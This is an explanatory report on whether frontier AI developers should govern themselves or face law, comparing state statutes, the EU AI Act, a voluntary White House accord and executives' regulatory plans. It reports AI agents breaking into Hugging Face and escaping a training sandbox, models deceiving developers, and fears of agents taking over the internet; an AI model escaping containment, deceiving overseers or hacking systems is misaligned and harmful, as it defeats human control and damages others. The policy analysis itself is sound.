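# Self-governance or law for advanced AI: the arguments of industry leaders and the evidence for them

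## What self-governance and statutory regulation mean for AI developers

Companies that train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems work under their own rules and a small number of recent laws. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI. Their chief executives and the head of the chipmaker Nvidia are among those who disagree about how far the law should regulate these developers' work.

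Self-governance means safety rules that companies write, apply and enforce on themselves, alone or by agreement with one another. Statutory regulation means duties that a legislature sets and a public authority or court enforces. Co-regulation mixes the two, with private bodies testing or auditing companies under government authority. A company that governs itself still answers to ordinary law, but it has no legal duties specific to how it builds its models. For example, Duball (2026) reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that OpenAI faces a class action under a California computer-fraud statute after its AI system broke into Hugging Face, another AI company.

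### Who counts as a frontier developer

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest current capability. A model is the trained core of an AI system. It is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine how inputs become outputs. Training adjusts these numbers. Capability is hard to write into a statute because nobody knows for certain what a model can do until it exists, so legislators have instead used the amount of computation that goes into training.

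California's law, known as SB 53, sets its threshold at 10^26 operations, where an operation is one elementary piece of arithmetic such as a multiplication. The statute's text appears in AGORA's online archive of AI legislation as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would have to run continuously for about 3,200 years to reach the threshold, and ten thousand such chips would need about 116 days. A California State Assembly analysis of an earlier bill, which the governor vetoed, pairs the same number of operations with a training cost above $100 million.

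The count includes later fine-tuning, so if a company uses 8 × 10^25 operations on the first training run and another 3 × 10^25 on fine-tuning, the total is 1.1 × 10^26 and the model is over the threshold. Most of the duties apply only to a "large" frontier developer, one whose revenue, together with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), New York and Illinois use the same two figures, though New York also requires more than $100 million in computing costs.

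A threshold of this kind is practical because a company can work out before training whether the law will cover it. However, it measures effort, which is only loosely tied to danger. California's legislators acknowledged in the statute that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, might one day pose catastrophic risks too, and that this might call for further legislation. The European Union (EU) instead applies its rules to a "provider", which the European Commission, the EU's executive, explains as a body that develops a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market, wherever the body is based.

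### Six arrangements, from weakest to strongest

The options range from a policy that a company can rewrite at will to a government power to keep a model off the market. In the table, a "transparency law" is one that makes developers publish their safety practices and report incidents but does not let government block a model. "Blocking power" is legal authority to stop a model from being trained, released or kept on the market.

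| Arrangement | Who writes the rule | Who checks | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company's own safety policy | The company | Its own staff | Whatever the company decides |
| A joint pledge | Several companies, sometimes with a government as host | Each signatory; rivals and the press, as far as they can see in | Embarrassment |
| A pledge with outside auditors | The same | An auditor whom the company hires | A bad report to the company's own board |
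| A transparency law | The legislature sets the duties; the company fills in its own safety standards | A public agency, mostly by reading what companies file | A civil penalty; the model stays available |
| Mandatory third-party testing | The legislature, with technical standards that it or others set | An independent tester whom the company must admit | A penalty and a failed test on file; the release stops only if the statute makes a pass a condition |
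| Blocking power | The legislature, with a regulator to fill in detail | The regulator, or experts it appoints | A demand to restrict or withdraw the model, with fines behind it |

### One model under each arrangement

Suppose a company with $10 billion in annual revenue finishes a model trained with more than 10^26 operations. Two weeks before launch, its staff find that the model gives expert-level help with making a biological weapon. The company's written policy forbids releasing such a model until a safeguard is in place, which will take three months. A rival plans to launch a comparable model in the meantime.

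If the company's own policy is the only constraint, the chief executive decides, and nobody outside the company need learn that the test took place. The chief executive may well choose to wait, but could also amend the policy and launch on schedule. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that on 28 September 2026 OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns. Sam Altman, then OpenAI's chief executive, said the next day that the company was "pacing" its progress. In this debate, pacing means deliberately slowing gains in capability so that safety work can keep up, without stopping development.

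If both companies have pledged to hold back a model with this test result, the company has less to lose by waiting, since its rival ought to wait as well. But neither can see the other's tests. *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) reports that President Donald Trump told reporters on 29 September 2026 that AI companies are "going to be policing each other". In the imagined case, the rival could not police the company, because only the company knows about the result.

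An outside auditor narrows that gap. Trump made his remark when six companies signed the White House Accord, formally the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, a voluntary commitment that provides for such auditors. The auditor would find the test result in the company's records, see that a launch would break the policy, and report this to a committee of the board. The directors might then stop the launch or go ahead with it. Duball found no announced mechanism for enforcing the accord, which Trump called "morally binding". An auditor who comes once a year could also arrive months after the launch. An embedded evaluator, an outside assessor with continuing, employee-like access inside the company, could learn of the result in the week it appears, but would have no more power to hold the model back.

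Under a transparency law like California's, the company must publish a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results by the day it deploys the model, though it may redact details for reasons such as public safety. It must also comply with its own published safety framework, so a launch that breaches the framework would violate the law. The state's attorney general could then seek a fine of up to $1 million, which is less than an hour's revenue for a company of this size. The law also protects a safety employee who reports the danger to the attorney general from retaliation, which may worry the company more than the fine.

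The same statute has two loopholes. First, the company can weaken its framework before the launch if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Second, the dangerous test result would not by itself trigger the duty to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, because the statute reserves that term for actual harm and a few other events. One such event is a model deceiving its developer, outside a test designed to provoke deception, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

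Illinois goes further by requiring a yearly independent audit from 2028. A pre-final text of the law, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, bars the auditor from having a financial interest in the developer, forbids payment that depends on the findings, and gives the auditor access to unredacted documents. *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Cooley, describes a shift from documenting how a company manages risk to demonstrating that its processes work. For the imagined model, the auditor would record the breach, a redacted report would become public, and the company would risk a penalty of up to $1 million, or $3 million for a later violation.

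Auditing a company, however, is different from testing a model. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, says the Illinois audits confirm that companies comply with their own standards. If the company had loosened its policy before the launch, the audit could still have found no violation. Under full mandatory testing, an outside laboratory would run the weapons test itself, against a standard that the company cannot edit. None of the three state laws requires that. Even if one did, a failed test would prevent the model's release only if the statute required a pass.

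The EU's AI Act is the working example of a law that lets a regulator block AI models. The European Commission's *Article 93* allows it to request that a provider reduce a serious risk, restrict a model's availability, or withdraw or recall it. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, can bring in independent experts to evaluate them, according to the recital in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94*. Fines can reach 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). For the imagined company, a 3% fine would be $300 million, compared with California's $1 million.

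So the Commission could keep the imagined model out of the EU until the safeguard is ready, while the company released it in other countries. The Commission would first have to find out about the test and then have staff able to judge it. The unit responsible had 36 staff shortly before the powers began (Stan, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026). A licensing system would be stricter, since the company could not release the model until a regulator approved it, much as with a new medicine. Early government access alone is much weaker than either. An American executive order of June 2026 invites developers to show certain models to security agencies before launch, but it gives the agencies no authority to approve or block them (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026).

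### Three separate questions

People who argue about "regulating AI" are often answering different questions, and an executive's answer to one does not settle the others.

One dispute is whether to legislate at all. In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei, OpenAI's Sam Altman and xAI's Elon Musk were calling for more government oversight while Trump led the opposition to it, according to ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026). Part of the case for a statute rests on existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. The California and Illinois laws use a lower threshold, "catastrophic risk", which starts at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. Opponents of legislation often worry about regulatory capture, in which regulation comes to serve the firms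 it governs, for example by shutting out smaller rivals. Americans also argue about which government should act. A federal law or order can override state laws on the same subject, which is called preemption, and California's SB 53 provides that it yields to federal law in such conflicts.

Another question is when to legislate. Someone can accept that a statute will be needed and still want to wait until the technology, or the methods for testing it, have settled. The White House Accord leaves room for this view by allowing that "it may make sense to codify these steps" over time. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called the accord "a start" on the day he signed. Support for a law "later" means little without a date or a condition that would trigger the law, because "later" can mean next year or never.

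The last choice is whether to regulate the model or the product built on it. If one customer used the imagined model for a homework tutor and another used it for a drug-design tool, a product rule would put duties on each seller according to the use, perhaps strict ones for the drug tool and lighter ones for the tutor. State laws on chatbots and automated decisions work roughly this way. A model rule puts the duty on the company that trained the model, whatever its customers build. The choice matters most before there is any product. SB 53 requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, so it would cover the imagined model even while it ran only on the company's own computers, when a rule limited to finished products would not yet apply.

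People can combine these answers freely. Someone might favour a statute for products now but none for models, or a law for models that takes effect only once capability passes an agreed level.

### The position in December 2026

The United States has no federal statute on frontier models. The six signatories of the White House Accord have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December, but their pledges are voluntary and the auditors have no deadline to finish, according to The Next Web's *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December* (2026). California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), regards as a national standard in practice. In the EU, the Commission has had enforcement powers over general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Stanciuc (2026) reported on 6 December, in *EU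 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, that formal investigations of the two companies could open as early as that month.

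## The case for law, as AI company leaders have published it

Several leaders of frontier developers have asked for laws that bind their own companies, and within about a year they moved from general statements to outlines of legislation. In November 2025, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the American television program *60 Minutes* that he was "deeply uncomfortable" with a few companies and a few people making the decisions about AI. When the interviewer asked who had elected him and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, Amodei replied, "No one. Honestly, no one" (Rogelberg, 2026, *'I'm deeply uncomfortable'*). The following April, Altman (2026) wrote in *Our principles* that democratic processes, not just AI labs, should shape the key decisions about AI.

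Those arguments are about authority and would hold even if every company were perfectly careful. The plans published from June 2026 onward rely more on an argument about danger and competition.

### The argument the plans share

Put as premises and a conclusion, the reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. The most capable AI models could soon cause a catastrophe, up to and including the loss of human control.
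2. A company that slows down alone loses ground to its rivals, while the danger from the rivals' models remains.
3. A pledge binds only the companies that sign it, and only for as long as they honor it.
4. Government can write and enforce rules that reduce the danger at an acceptable cost.
5. Therefore the law should hold every frontier developer to the same safety rules.

In support of the first premise, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote in September that he feared a swarm of AI agents could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months, using a botnet (a network of hijacked computers), and do perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He was extrapolating from the Hugging Face break-in, assuming that later agents would be as badly behaved and more capable. In November, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, wrote that even a perfectly aligned system,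 one that pursues the goals its developers intend, might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding (quoted in VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *AI leaders beg*). Neither statement is a measurement, though Amodei's gives a date, between March and September 2027.

Some direct testimony supports the second premise. In *Built for broad benefit*, published in June, Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), described the incentives of commercial and national competition as "hard to escape". Amodei said on a podcast in February that Anthropic was under "an incredible amount of commercial pressure" and that its safety work added to the difficulty. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from an isolated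 training environment, and that the pause came "at a real competitive cost".

That pause also counts against the strongest form of the premise, since a company did slow down alone. Anthropic did too, putting off the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. The companies' experience supports a weaker claim, that a developer can manage a delay of weeks. In September, Amodei hoped for an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability, and no company has tried to wait that long by itself.

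By November Amodei was blunt about the third premise. VandeHei and Allen quote him as saying, "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law." He still sees some use in voluntary action. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. Once a few had done so, he writes, the other companies almost always took more interest in the practice. He calls this the "Race to the Top". But the pressure works only on a company that minds losing those recruits, and Amodei says it works less well when the careful company is not in the lead.

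The companies might also need government support even if they all wanted to cooperate. Amodei wrote in September that some forms of coordination that would slow AI down are "legally challenging" without it. He presumably had competition law in mind, which generally forbids rivals from agreeing to limit production.

Mustafa Suleyman, chief executive of Microsoft's AI division, told Axios in an interview around the start of December 2026, "There is no path forward without regulation." That statement rules out self-governance as a complete answer but leaves open who would regulate, at what stage and with what powers, so a supporter of California's transparency law and a supporter of licensing could both agree with it.

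The fourth premise gets the least argument in most of these statements, and it is the one on which Amodei changed his mind.

### Why Amodei once wanted only transparency

Amodei explains the change in his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*. In 2023 and 2024, he writes, Anthropic already believed that AI might one day help someone make biological weapons that threatened millions of people, or might misbehave on its own in ways that threatened humanity. But the company did not know what form the risks would take, how best to test for them, or which countermeasures would work.

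He connected this ignorance to two older ideas about regulation. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued that central authorities lack the scattered knowledge they need to make good economic decisions. The Collingridge dilemma is that a technology's effects are hard to foresee while it is still easy to control, and by the time they are clear, it has become difficult to control. Amodei concluded that a detailed AI statute at that date would probably have created paperwork and missed the worst dangers.

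Amodei proposed transparency rules that would let outsiders watch the risks emerge. Legislators could later use the evidence to write narrow rules against the dangers that had proved real. Anthropic therefore supported the California, New York and Illinois laws. In June 2025, Amodei also opposed a proposal in Congress to stop states from regulating AI for ten years.

He says he changed his mind because of evidence from Anthropic's own model, Claude Mythos Preview, from the spring of 2026. It showed that frontier models posed "very real risks to cybersecurity", including to banks and critical infrastructure. He wrote that it was time to move to binding regulation.

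The account fits what he did in public, but the evidence he cites is narrower than the law he proposes. Mythos was evidence about hacking. In the same essay he writes only that biological risks "may soon follow" and that serious risks from AI acting on its own "may not be far behind". So in June he was asking for mandatory tests in some areas where, by his own description, the danger had not yet arrived. He could answer that the Collingridge dilemma is a reason to act before it does, and his complaint that Congress can take several years to act supports that answer. That answer is awkward, though, because it applies nearly as well to 2024. Waiting for undeniable evidence was always going to cause delay, and he concedes that the early steps policymakers are now taking are at least a year behind the technology.

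His views on slowing AI down changed in the same way. He saw little sense in a pause in 2023 because the models of that period were too weak to show the behavior that worried people, so researchers could not have used the time well. He compared studying those models to running experiments on bacteria to learn about human psychology. In September 2026, he wrote that current models are a rich source of evidence about what goes wrong.

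### An aviation regulator for AI

Amodei's model in June was the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American agency that certifies aircraft designs before airlines may fly them. Cars, aircraft and medicines are essential to the economy, he argued, and can kill many people if someone designs or operates them badly. His scheme would work in this order:

- A developer trains a model with more than a set amount of computing power, which brings the model under the law.
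- A qualified outside tester measures its risk in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research and development that could speed up the other dangers.
- The government considers the results. If it finds an unacceptable risk in one of those areas, it can block the release or deter it.
- The developer must protect the model's weights from theft, have people try to break its defenses, and promptly report safety incidents in the same areas.

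The tester could be a government agency or a private organization that the government authorizes and inspects. The second version, which Amodei calls a "regulatory markets" approach, would be a form of co-regulation.

Amodei would limit the power to block a model to the listed risks, and the statute would need protections against political favoritism and arbitrary decisions. A president could not use the power to keep a chatbot off the market because he disliked its political opinions, nor could a regulator use it because she feared for office jobs. For products that other industries develop with AI's help, such as new drugs, Amodei thinks slow approval is the greater danger and wants regulators to prepare to make decisions faster.

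These limits matter because the federal government was already holding models back without such a law. In the weeks around the essay, it stepped in twice over fears of hacking, to restrict or delay first Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models and then OpenAI's GPT-5.6, according to The Next Web's *AI’s fiercest rivals just agreed on one thing*. A law of the kind Amodei wants would give the government a stronger power than it had and define the grounds for using it.

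### How much power Washington should have

By July 2026 Amodei, Altman and Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, had published plans within about five weeks of each other. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* compared the plans. All three men wanted independent testers to examine frontier models before public release, and a body that could set standards, certify compliance and limit access to models it judged too dangerous. They also wanted the United States to take the lead, and none wanted a broad crackdown on AI. They disagreed about whether the government should have the last word.

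Hassabis modeled his proposal on FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body that polices American stockbrokers under the supervision of a federal agency. AI companies would fund a similar body, and the federal government would oversee it. Developers would at first submit their models for review voluntarily, with no legal penalty for refusing. The reviews could later become a condition for selling in the American market. Starting with voluntary reviews would let the body begin work without waiting for Congress, but the company most in need of a review could decline it until someone decides to make reviews compulsory. The design's effectiveness therefore depends heavily on what would trigger that decision.

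Altman's plan, set out in the *Financial Times*, borrowed from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. An international forum under American leadership would certify countries and companies against common safety standards. Those that complied would get access to frontier models and markets, and the rest would risk losing it. The plan addresses a problem that a purely American statute cannot, since a foreign developer may never need permission from an AI equivalent of the FAA. But it would have no force until many governments agreed to it. In the June essay with Pachocki, Altman had written that such an organization should enable the world to slow frontier development when necessary, and in September he told the United Nations Security Council that countries should adopt shared standards.

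Leaders of rival companies praised the Hassabis plan. Altman called it "thoughtful", Elon Musk called it "a good starting point", and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called it "excellent", although it would initially give the government much less power than Anthropic was asking for. Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Suleyman's company, Microsoft, also welcomed the plan, but Microsoft gave no more detailed position in this exchange.

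| Plan | Who would set standards and check | What government could do |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei, June 2026 | A federal agency, or private testers that the government authorizes | Block or reverse a release from the first day |
| Hassabis, July 2026 | A body that industry funds and the federal government oversees | Oversee voluntary reviews, and perhaps later make them a condition of market access |
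| Altman, July 2026 | An international forum led by the United States | Withhold access to models and markets, together with other governments |
| Amodei, November 2026 | Independent auditors, with evaluators inside the companies | Block training as well as release |
| Altman and Brockman, November 2026 | Not yet specified | Not yet specified |

Axios reported in July that all three leaders also preferred national rules to a patchwork of state ones. By the end of November, Amodei's position had changed, or at least become more careful. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes a passage in which Amodei wrote that a federal law should mainly set minimum requirements, with states free to go further in most areas. Amodei added that obeying the law should not protect a company from lawsuits, so victims could still sue if a model passed every required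 test but caused harm because its developer had been careless. Mowshowitz agreed on both points and would let federal law override state law only on the specific matters it already covers.

By that time Hassabis had moved from chief executive to chair of Google DeepMind and was also chief scientist of its parent, Alphabet. On 30 November he endorsed British prime minister Andy Burnham's call for a global pact on the principle that humans must always control AI. He said he looked forward to working with governments "to get this balance right". The endorsement adds an international element to his July plan, but developers could not tell from the principle alone what they would have to do differently.

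### Five principles and a waiting period

Amodei's essay of 30 November proposes more than the June plan did. By then he had become convinced that AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. A check before release, like the one in the June plan, comes too late to address this, because months before any customer sees a new model, its developer can use it internally to work on the next one. The Hugging Face agents were also not on sale when they did their damage.

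The new outline accordingly moves some of the checks inside the company. It has five principles:

- **Risk assessment requirements**, which would oblige developers to analyze the dangers of their models.
- **Testing and auditing** by independent outsiders.
- **Embedded evaluators**, whose job, as Amodei described it in September, is to verify safety commitments, report incidents and examine how a company trains its models as well as the finished result.
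- **A speed limit** to prevent full recursive self-improvement.
- **Pacing the frontier** of AI.

The speed limit is the most concrete of these. A developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help develop the next one, which would give its staff and the evaluators time to look for problems in the model first.

How much this would slow development depends on how fast the cycle already runs. Suppose a company needs 120 days to build each new model once the previous one starts helping, and makes no progress while it waits. Without the rule, it produces about three generations a year. A 60-day wait stretches the cycle to 180 days, or two generations a year, and a 90-day wait stretches it to 210 days, or about 1.7. The real effect would be smaller, since the researchers and the older model would keep working during the wait. But if AI later cut the 120 days to 30, the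 wait would become the larger part of the cycle, and under a 60-day rule the company could never exceed about six generations a year, however fast it worked. The rule therefore slows a fast cycle proportionally more than a slow one, which seems to be the intention.

A rule on how a company uses its own model would be hard to enforce from outside, because that use leaves no public trace. A regulator who only read published reports would have to take the company's word, so the embedded evaluators matter to the rest of the plan. Amodei calls them the key to making any commitment on pace verifiable and compares them to the supervisors whom bank regulators sometimes station inside banks.

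Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a waiting period of only 14 days. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, citing Reuters, notes that this is far shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei wants the law to require. A critic could say the company is asking for a rule it will not follow. But the gap is also what we would expect if the second premise of the shared argument is true, because a developer would then accept a short delay when it alone has to wait, and one at least four times as long if its rivals had to wait too. The gap doesn't show which reading is right, but a law imposing the longer wait on everyone would.

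One objection to slowing American companies by law is that the law would not bind Chinese developers. According to Mowshowitz's summary, Amodei responds that the United States has other means of restraining China and a large enough lead to take reasonable precautions. Amodei supports three bills in Congress aimed at restraining China, and his September plan paired talks with China on safety with continued limits on chip exports.

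### Limits on superintelligence, and perplexity as the yardstick

On the same day as Amodei's essay, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and Brockman, proposed limits on how capable superintelligence (AI well beyond human ability) may become relative to people. Altman and Brockman accept that competition between companies drives progress and helps prevent a concentration of power, and that countries have a growing stake in having the best systems. But they argue that humanity's control over its own future still justifies these limits. They would rather never build superintelligence than give up that control.

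The ceiling could rise as safety methods improve and people become more capable, but developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. For example, they might agree to stop at a certain level until they could show that their monitoring reliably catches a model that hides what it is doing. OpenAI says the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do.

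A moving ceiling needs something to measure height with. Eight days earlier Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, had suggested perplexity, a standard measure of how well a language model predicts text. (The search company of the same name has nothing to do with it.) In the first and largest stage of training, called pretraining, a model learns to guess the next token of a text, a token being a word or a piece of one. Testers then give it text that it has not seen and record the probability *p* that it assigned to each token that actually came next. The penalty for each token is −log *p*. A confident and correct guess, with *p* = 0.9, costs about 0.1, and a poor one, with *p* = 0.1, costs about 2.3. The average over all *N* tokens is the log-perplexity, also called the loss:

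log-perplexity = −(1/*N*) × (log *p*₁ + log *p*₂ + … + log *p*ₙ)

Lower scores are better. KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) explains that OpenAI measured its models on its own internal source code. GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A later model at about 0.76 started to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). If the scores use natural logarithms, as is usual, they correspond to typical probabilities of 37%, 40%, 47% and roughly 50% for the right token. Pachocki associates these small steps with very large differences in what the models can do.

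He trusts the number because he sees prediction as the source of a model's intelligence and thinks the other techniques mostly harness what pretraining has produced. Perplexity also has a practical advantage over the computing thresholds in the American state laws. If a developer learns to train an equally capable model with a tenth of the computing power, the model could fall below a threshold of 10^26 operations, but its perplexity would still reveal its capability. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, welcomed the publication and called perplexity a natural metric for setting limits.

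### What perplexity leaves out

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that a limit based on loss alone has serious drawbacks.

One problem is that loss ignores the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and receives rewards for success. Much of a current model's skill at science and programming comes from that stage. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. A perplexity limit would have treated them the same.

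Kaplan also expects a limit to change what companies do. If they could no longer improve pretraining, they would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems. They could develop better training methods while they waited, and would then be ready to advance quickly when the limit rose. He thinks companies could game the measure fairly easily.

Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) point out in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that a developer could game the limit simply by building an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z. The model would give almost no probability to any token containing a Z, so it would incur an enormous penalty whenever one appeared in the test text. Its score would look poor, and the developer could keep making it smarter without breaching the limit.

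Log-perplexity is also hard to compare between companies, because they cut text into tokens differently. Suppose two companies' models each receive a total penalty of 990 on the same file. If one company's method cuts the file into 1,000 tokens, its model's log-perplexity is 0.99. If the other's cuts it into 900 larger tokens, its model scores 1.10 and appears weaker, although the two models are equally good.

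How much would a perplexity limit slow AI down, then? OpenAI's history gives one indication. Mowshowitz reads its graph as showing little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, nearly three years apart. A limit slightly beyond GPT-4's score would therefore have allowed most of the progress that OpenAI made in that period, including the whole shift to models that reason at length before they answer. From GPT-5.3 onward, though, the scores improved steeply, so a limit would bite much harder now than it would have in 2024. (The philosopher Toby Ord has raised the possibility that the shape of the curve is partly an artifact of measurement, and OpenAI acknowledges that its test set is small.)

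Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, studied models whose weights anyone can download, comparing how fast capability scores rose overall with how fast they rose among models of the same perplexity. The second rate was 52% of the first (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the best models were gaining ten points a year, models with no improvement in pretraining would still gain about five. On that estimate, a perplexity limit could at most halve the speed of progress. It might do less, since companies would move staff and computing power into whatever the limit did not cover. Ivanov is also unsure whether the result applies to the leading companies' private models.

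Pachocki had already conceded much of this in his post: companies are hard to compare, there is no link to tests that someone could act on, progress also happens outside pretraining, and nobody knows how low the loss can go. He also proposed limits based on perplexity "and other measurements", so Kaplan's objections apply most strongly to a limit based on perplexity alone, which is not quite what Pachocki proposed. Larsen and colleagues, whose position is close to Kaplan's, think a perplexity limit would be good, though less good than other ways of pacing AI, and could be one part of a larger scheme.

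A limit that combined several measures would still need a specific cutoff. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which score. If so, a committee choosing between 0.72 and 0.70 would have little idea which abilities it was permitting.

### Whether the plans are too vague or too weak

Twelve days before the two November proposals, Leicht (2026) complained in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that no one knew what pacing meant or how anyone would carry it out. He wrote that it is very easy to favor pacing and much harder to defend one of the many flawed mechanisms for doing it. Amodei's waiting period addresses part of this complaint by specifying an act, a type of inspector and a length of time, so people can now debate whether 60 days is enough.

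OpenAI's proposal leaves more questions open. Constantin points out that it does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respected it, or what would happen to one that did not. It also fits poorly with the argument for law, because Altman and Brockman ask developers to agree on limits and write that every frontier lab should be willing to make the same commitment. Such an agreement is a joint pledge unless a government enforces it, and the third premise of the shared argument was that pledges do not bind everyone. Altman has connected the perplexity idea to the White House Accord, which is also voluntary. OpenAI has replied to the charge of vagueness, in effect, that the choice is not its own to make, because society must decide how far AI should exceed human intelligence. That is consistent with what Altman wrote in April about democratic decisions, but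 society has no procedure for making this one, and the body he proposed in July to coordinate such decisions does not exist.

Other critics find the plans clear but far too mild. Mowshowitz accepts that Anthropic can pull its competitors toward its own standards, but he considers those standards "woefully inadequate", so he thinks winning the Race to the Top would not make anyone safe. He reads Amodei as assuming, more than arguing, that competent engineering and moderate caution can reduce the risk to an acceptable level. Some people inside the companies seem to share this doubt. VandeHei and Allen cite reporting from late November that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic believed their most powerful internal models could no longer be released safely, and that some wanted to stop training new ones.

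In reply to calls for a full stop, Amodei writes that a pause is infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, the benefits are large, and he believes safe development is possible. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe development was impossible. In June he had written that the most powerful systems might come to resemble material for nuclear weapons more than aircraft, and would then call for more aggressive measures than an FAA-style regulator could provide, but that legislators should first deal with the dangers emerging now.

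His disagreement with Mowshowitz is therefore largely about whether careful work can make very capable AI safe, which no statute can settle. Within days, David Sacks, co-chair of the president's council on science and technology, criticized Amodei's plan from the opposite side, calling it "regulatory capture".

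## The case for letting the industry grow first, as its advocates have stated it

Sacks's charge of regulatory capture is part of a broader case against regulating AI models now. Its best-known advocate is Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, which makes the chips used for most of the largest models. Sacks has made this case since he was the White House's AI and crypto czar, a post he left in March 2026. President Trump and the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, have also made versions of it.

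None of the advocates appears to have put the case as "growth first, regulation later", though that would be a natural summary. Huang came closest on 9 April 2026, in a public conversation at Stanford University. Lee (2026) reports in *Huang and Khanna* that he said a government that regulates AI must also consider how to nurture it, and that he warned against "premature regulation". "Premature" implies that a right time will come, but Huang did not tie that time to a date or to the size of the industry.

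### Huang's advice to developers and lawmakers

In mid-September 2026, days after Amodei called for slowing frontier AI development, Huang told Dreamforce, Salesforce's conference in San Francisco, "The market forces are already there, we don't need any new laws" (Ingham, 2026, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says AI needs no new laws or regulations*). He said companies should run as fast as they can and pause whenever they feel something is not under control. *Нам не потрібне регулювання ШІ* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian account of the speech, adds that he described safety as an engineering problem, not a legal one, and denied that companies must choose between speed and safety.

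On 17 September, at an AI meeting that King Charles held in Scotland, Huang proposed a larger role for lawmakers. He argued that because AI underlies many products, the law should govern the products. *Regulate the products* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports his view that healthcare, transport and entertainment already have their own rules. He said authorities should watch for AI deployments that go wrong and add to existing laws where necessary. He also wanted developers to strictly test products in sealed laboratories before release, as engineers do with cars and aircraft engines.

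Six days later the *New York Times* published a long podcast interview with Huang by Ezra Klein. *'Don't ship the product'* (Dina, 2026) describes how Huang blamed the Hugging Face break-in on two engineering failures. The first was in containment, because the testers had not isolated the agents properly. The second was in alignment, which he explained as telling software which ways of reaching its objective are off limits. If developers said they could not contain their experiments at all, he added, "we have to shut the labs down".

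That remedy is harsher than most of what Amodei and Altman have proposed, and it does not specify who would apply it. A company could close its own laboratory, but if it refused, someone would need legal power to close it, and no American statute on frontier models provides that power.

In the same interview, Huang backed third-party safety auditors, one of the requests in a letter that more than 1,300 AI company employees had signed. A company can hire auditors voluntarily, as the White House Accord provides, or the law can require them, as Illinois will. Huang had just said that no new laws were needed, so he presumably meant voluntary audits.

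Huang's position is less absolute than his Dreamforce remark suggests. In June he had told the Associated Press that AI needed some government regulation and safety standards (Boak, 2026, *Jensen Huang on his relationship with Trump*). The two statements are consistent if he accepts standards, outside checks and laws on products, and objects mainly to a new law on the models themselves.

### What the White House prefers

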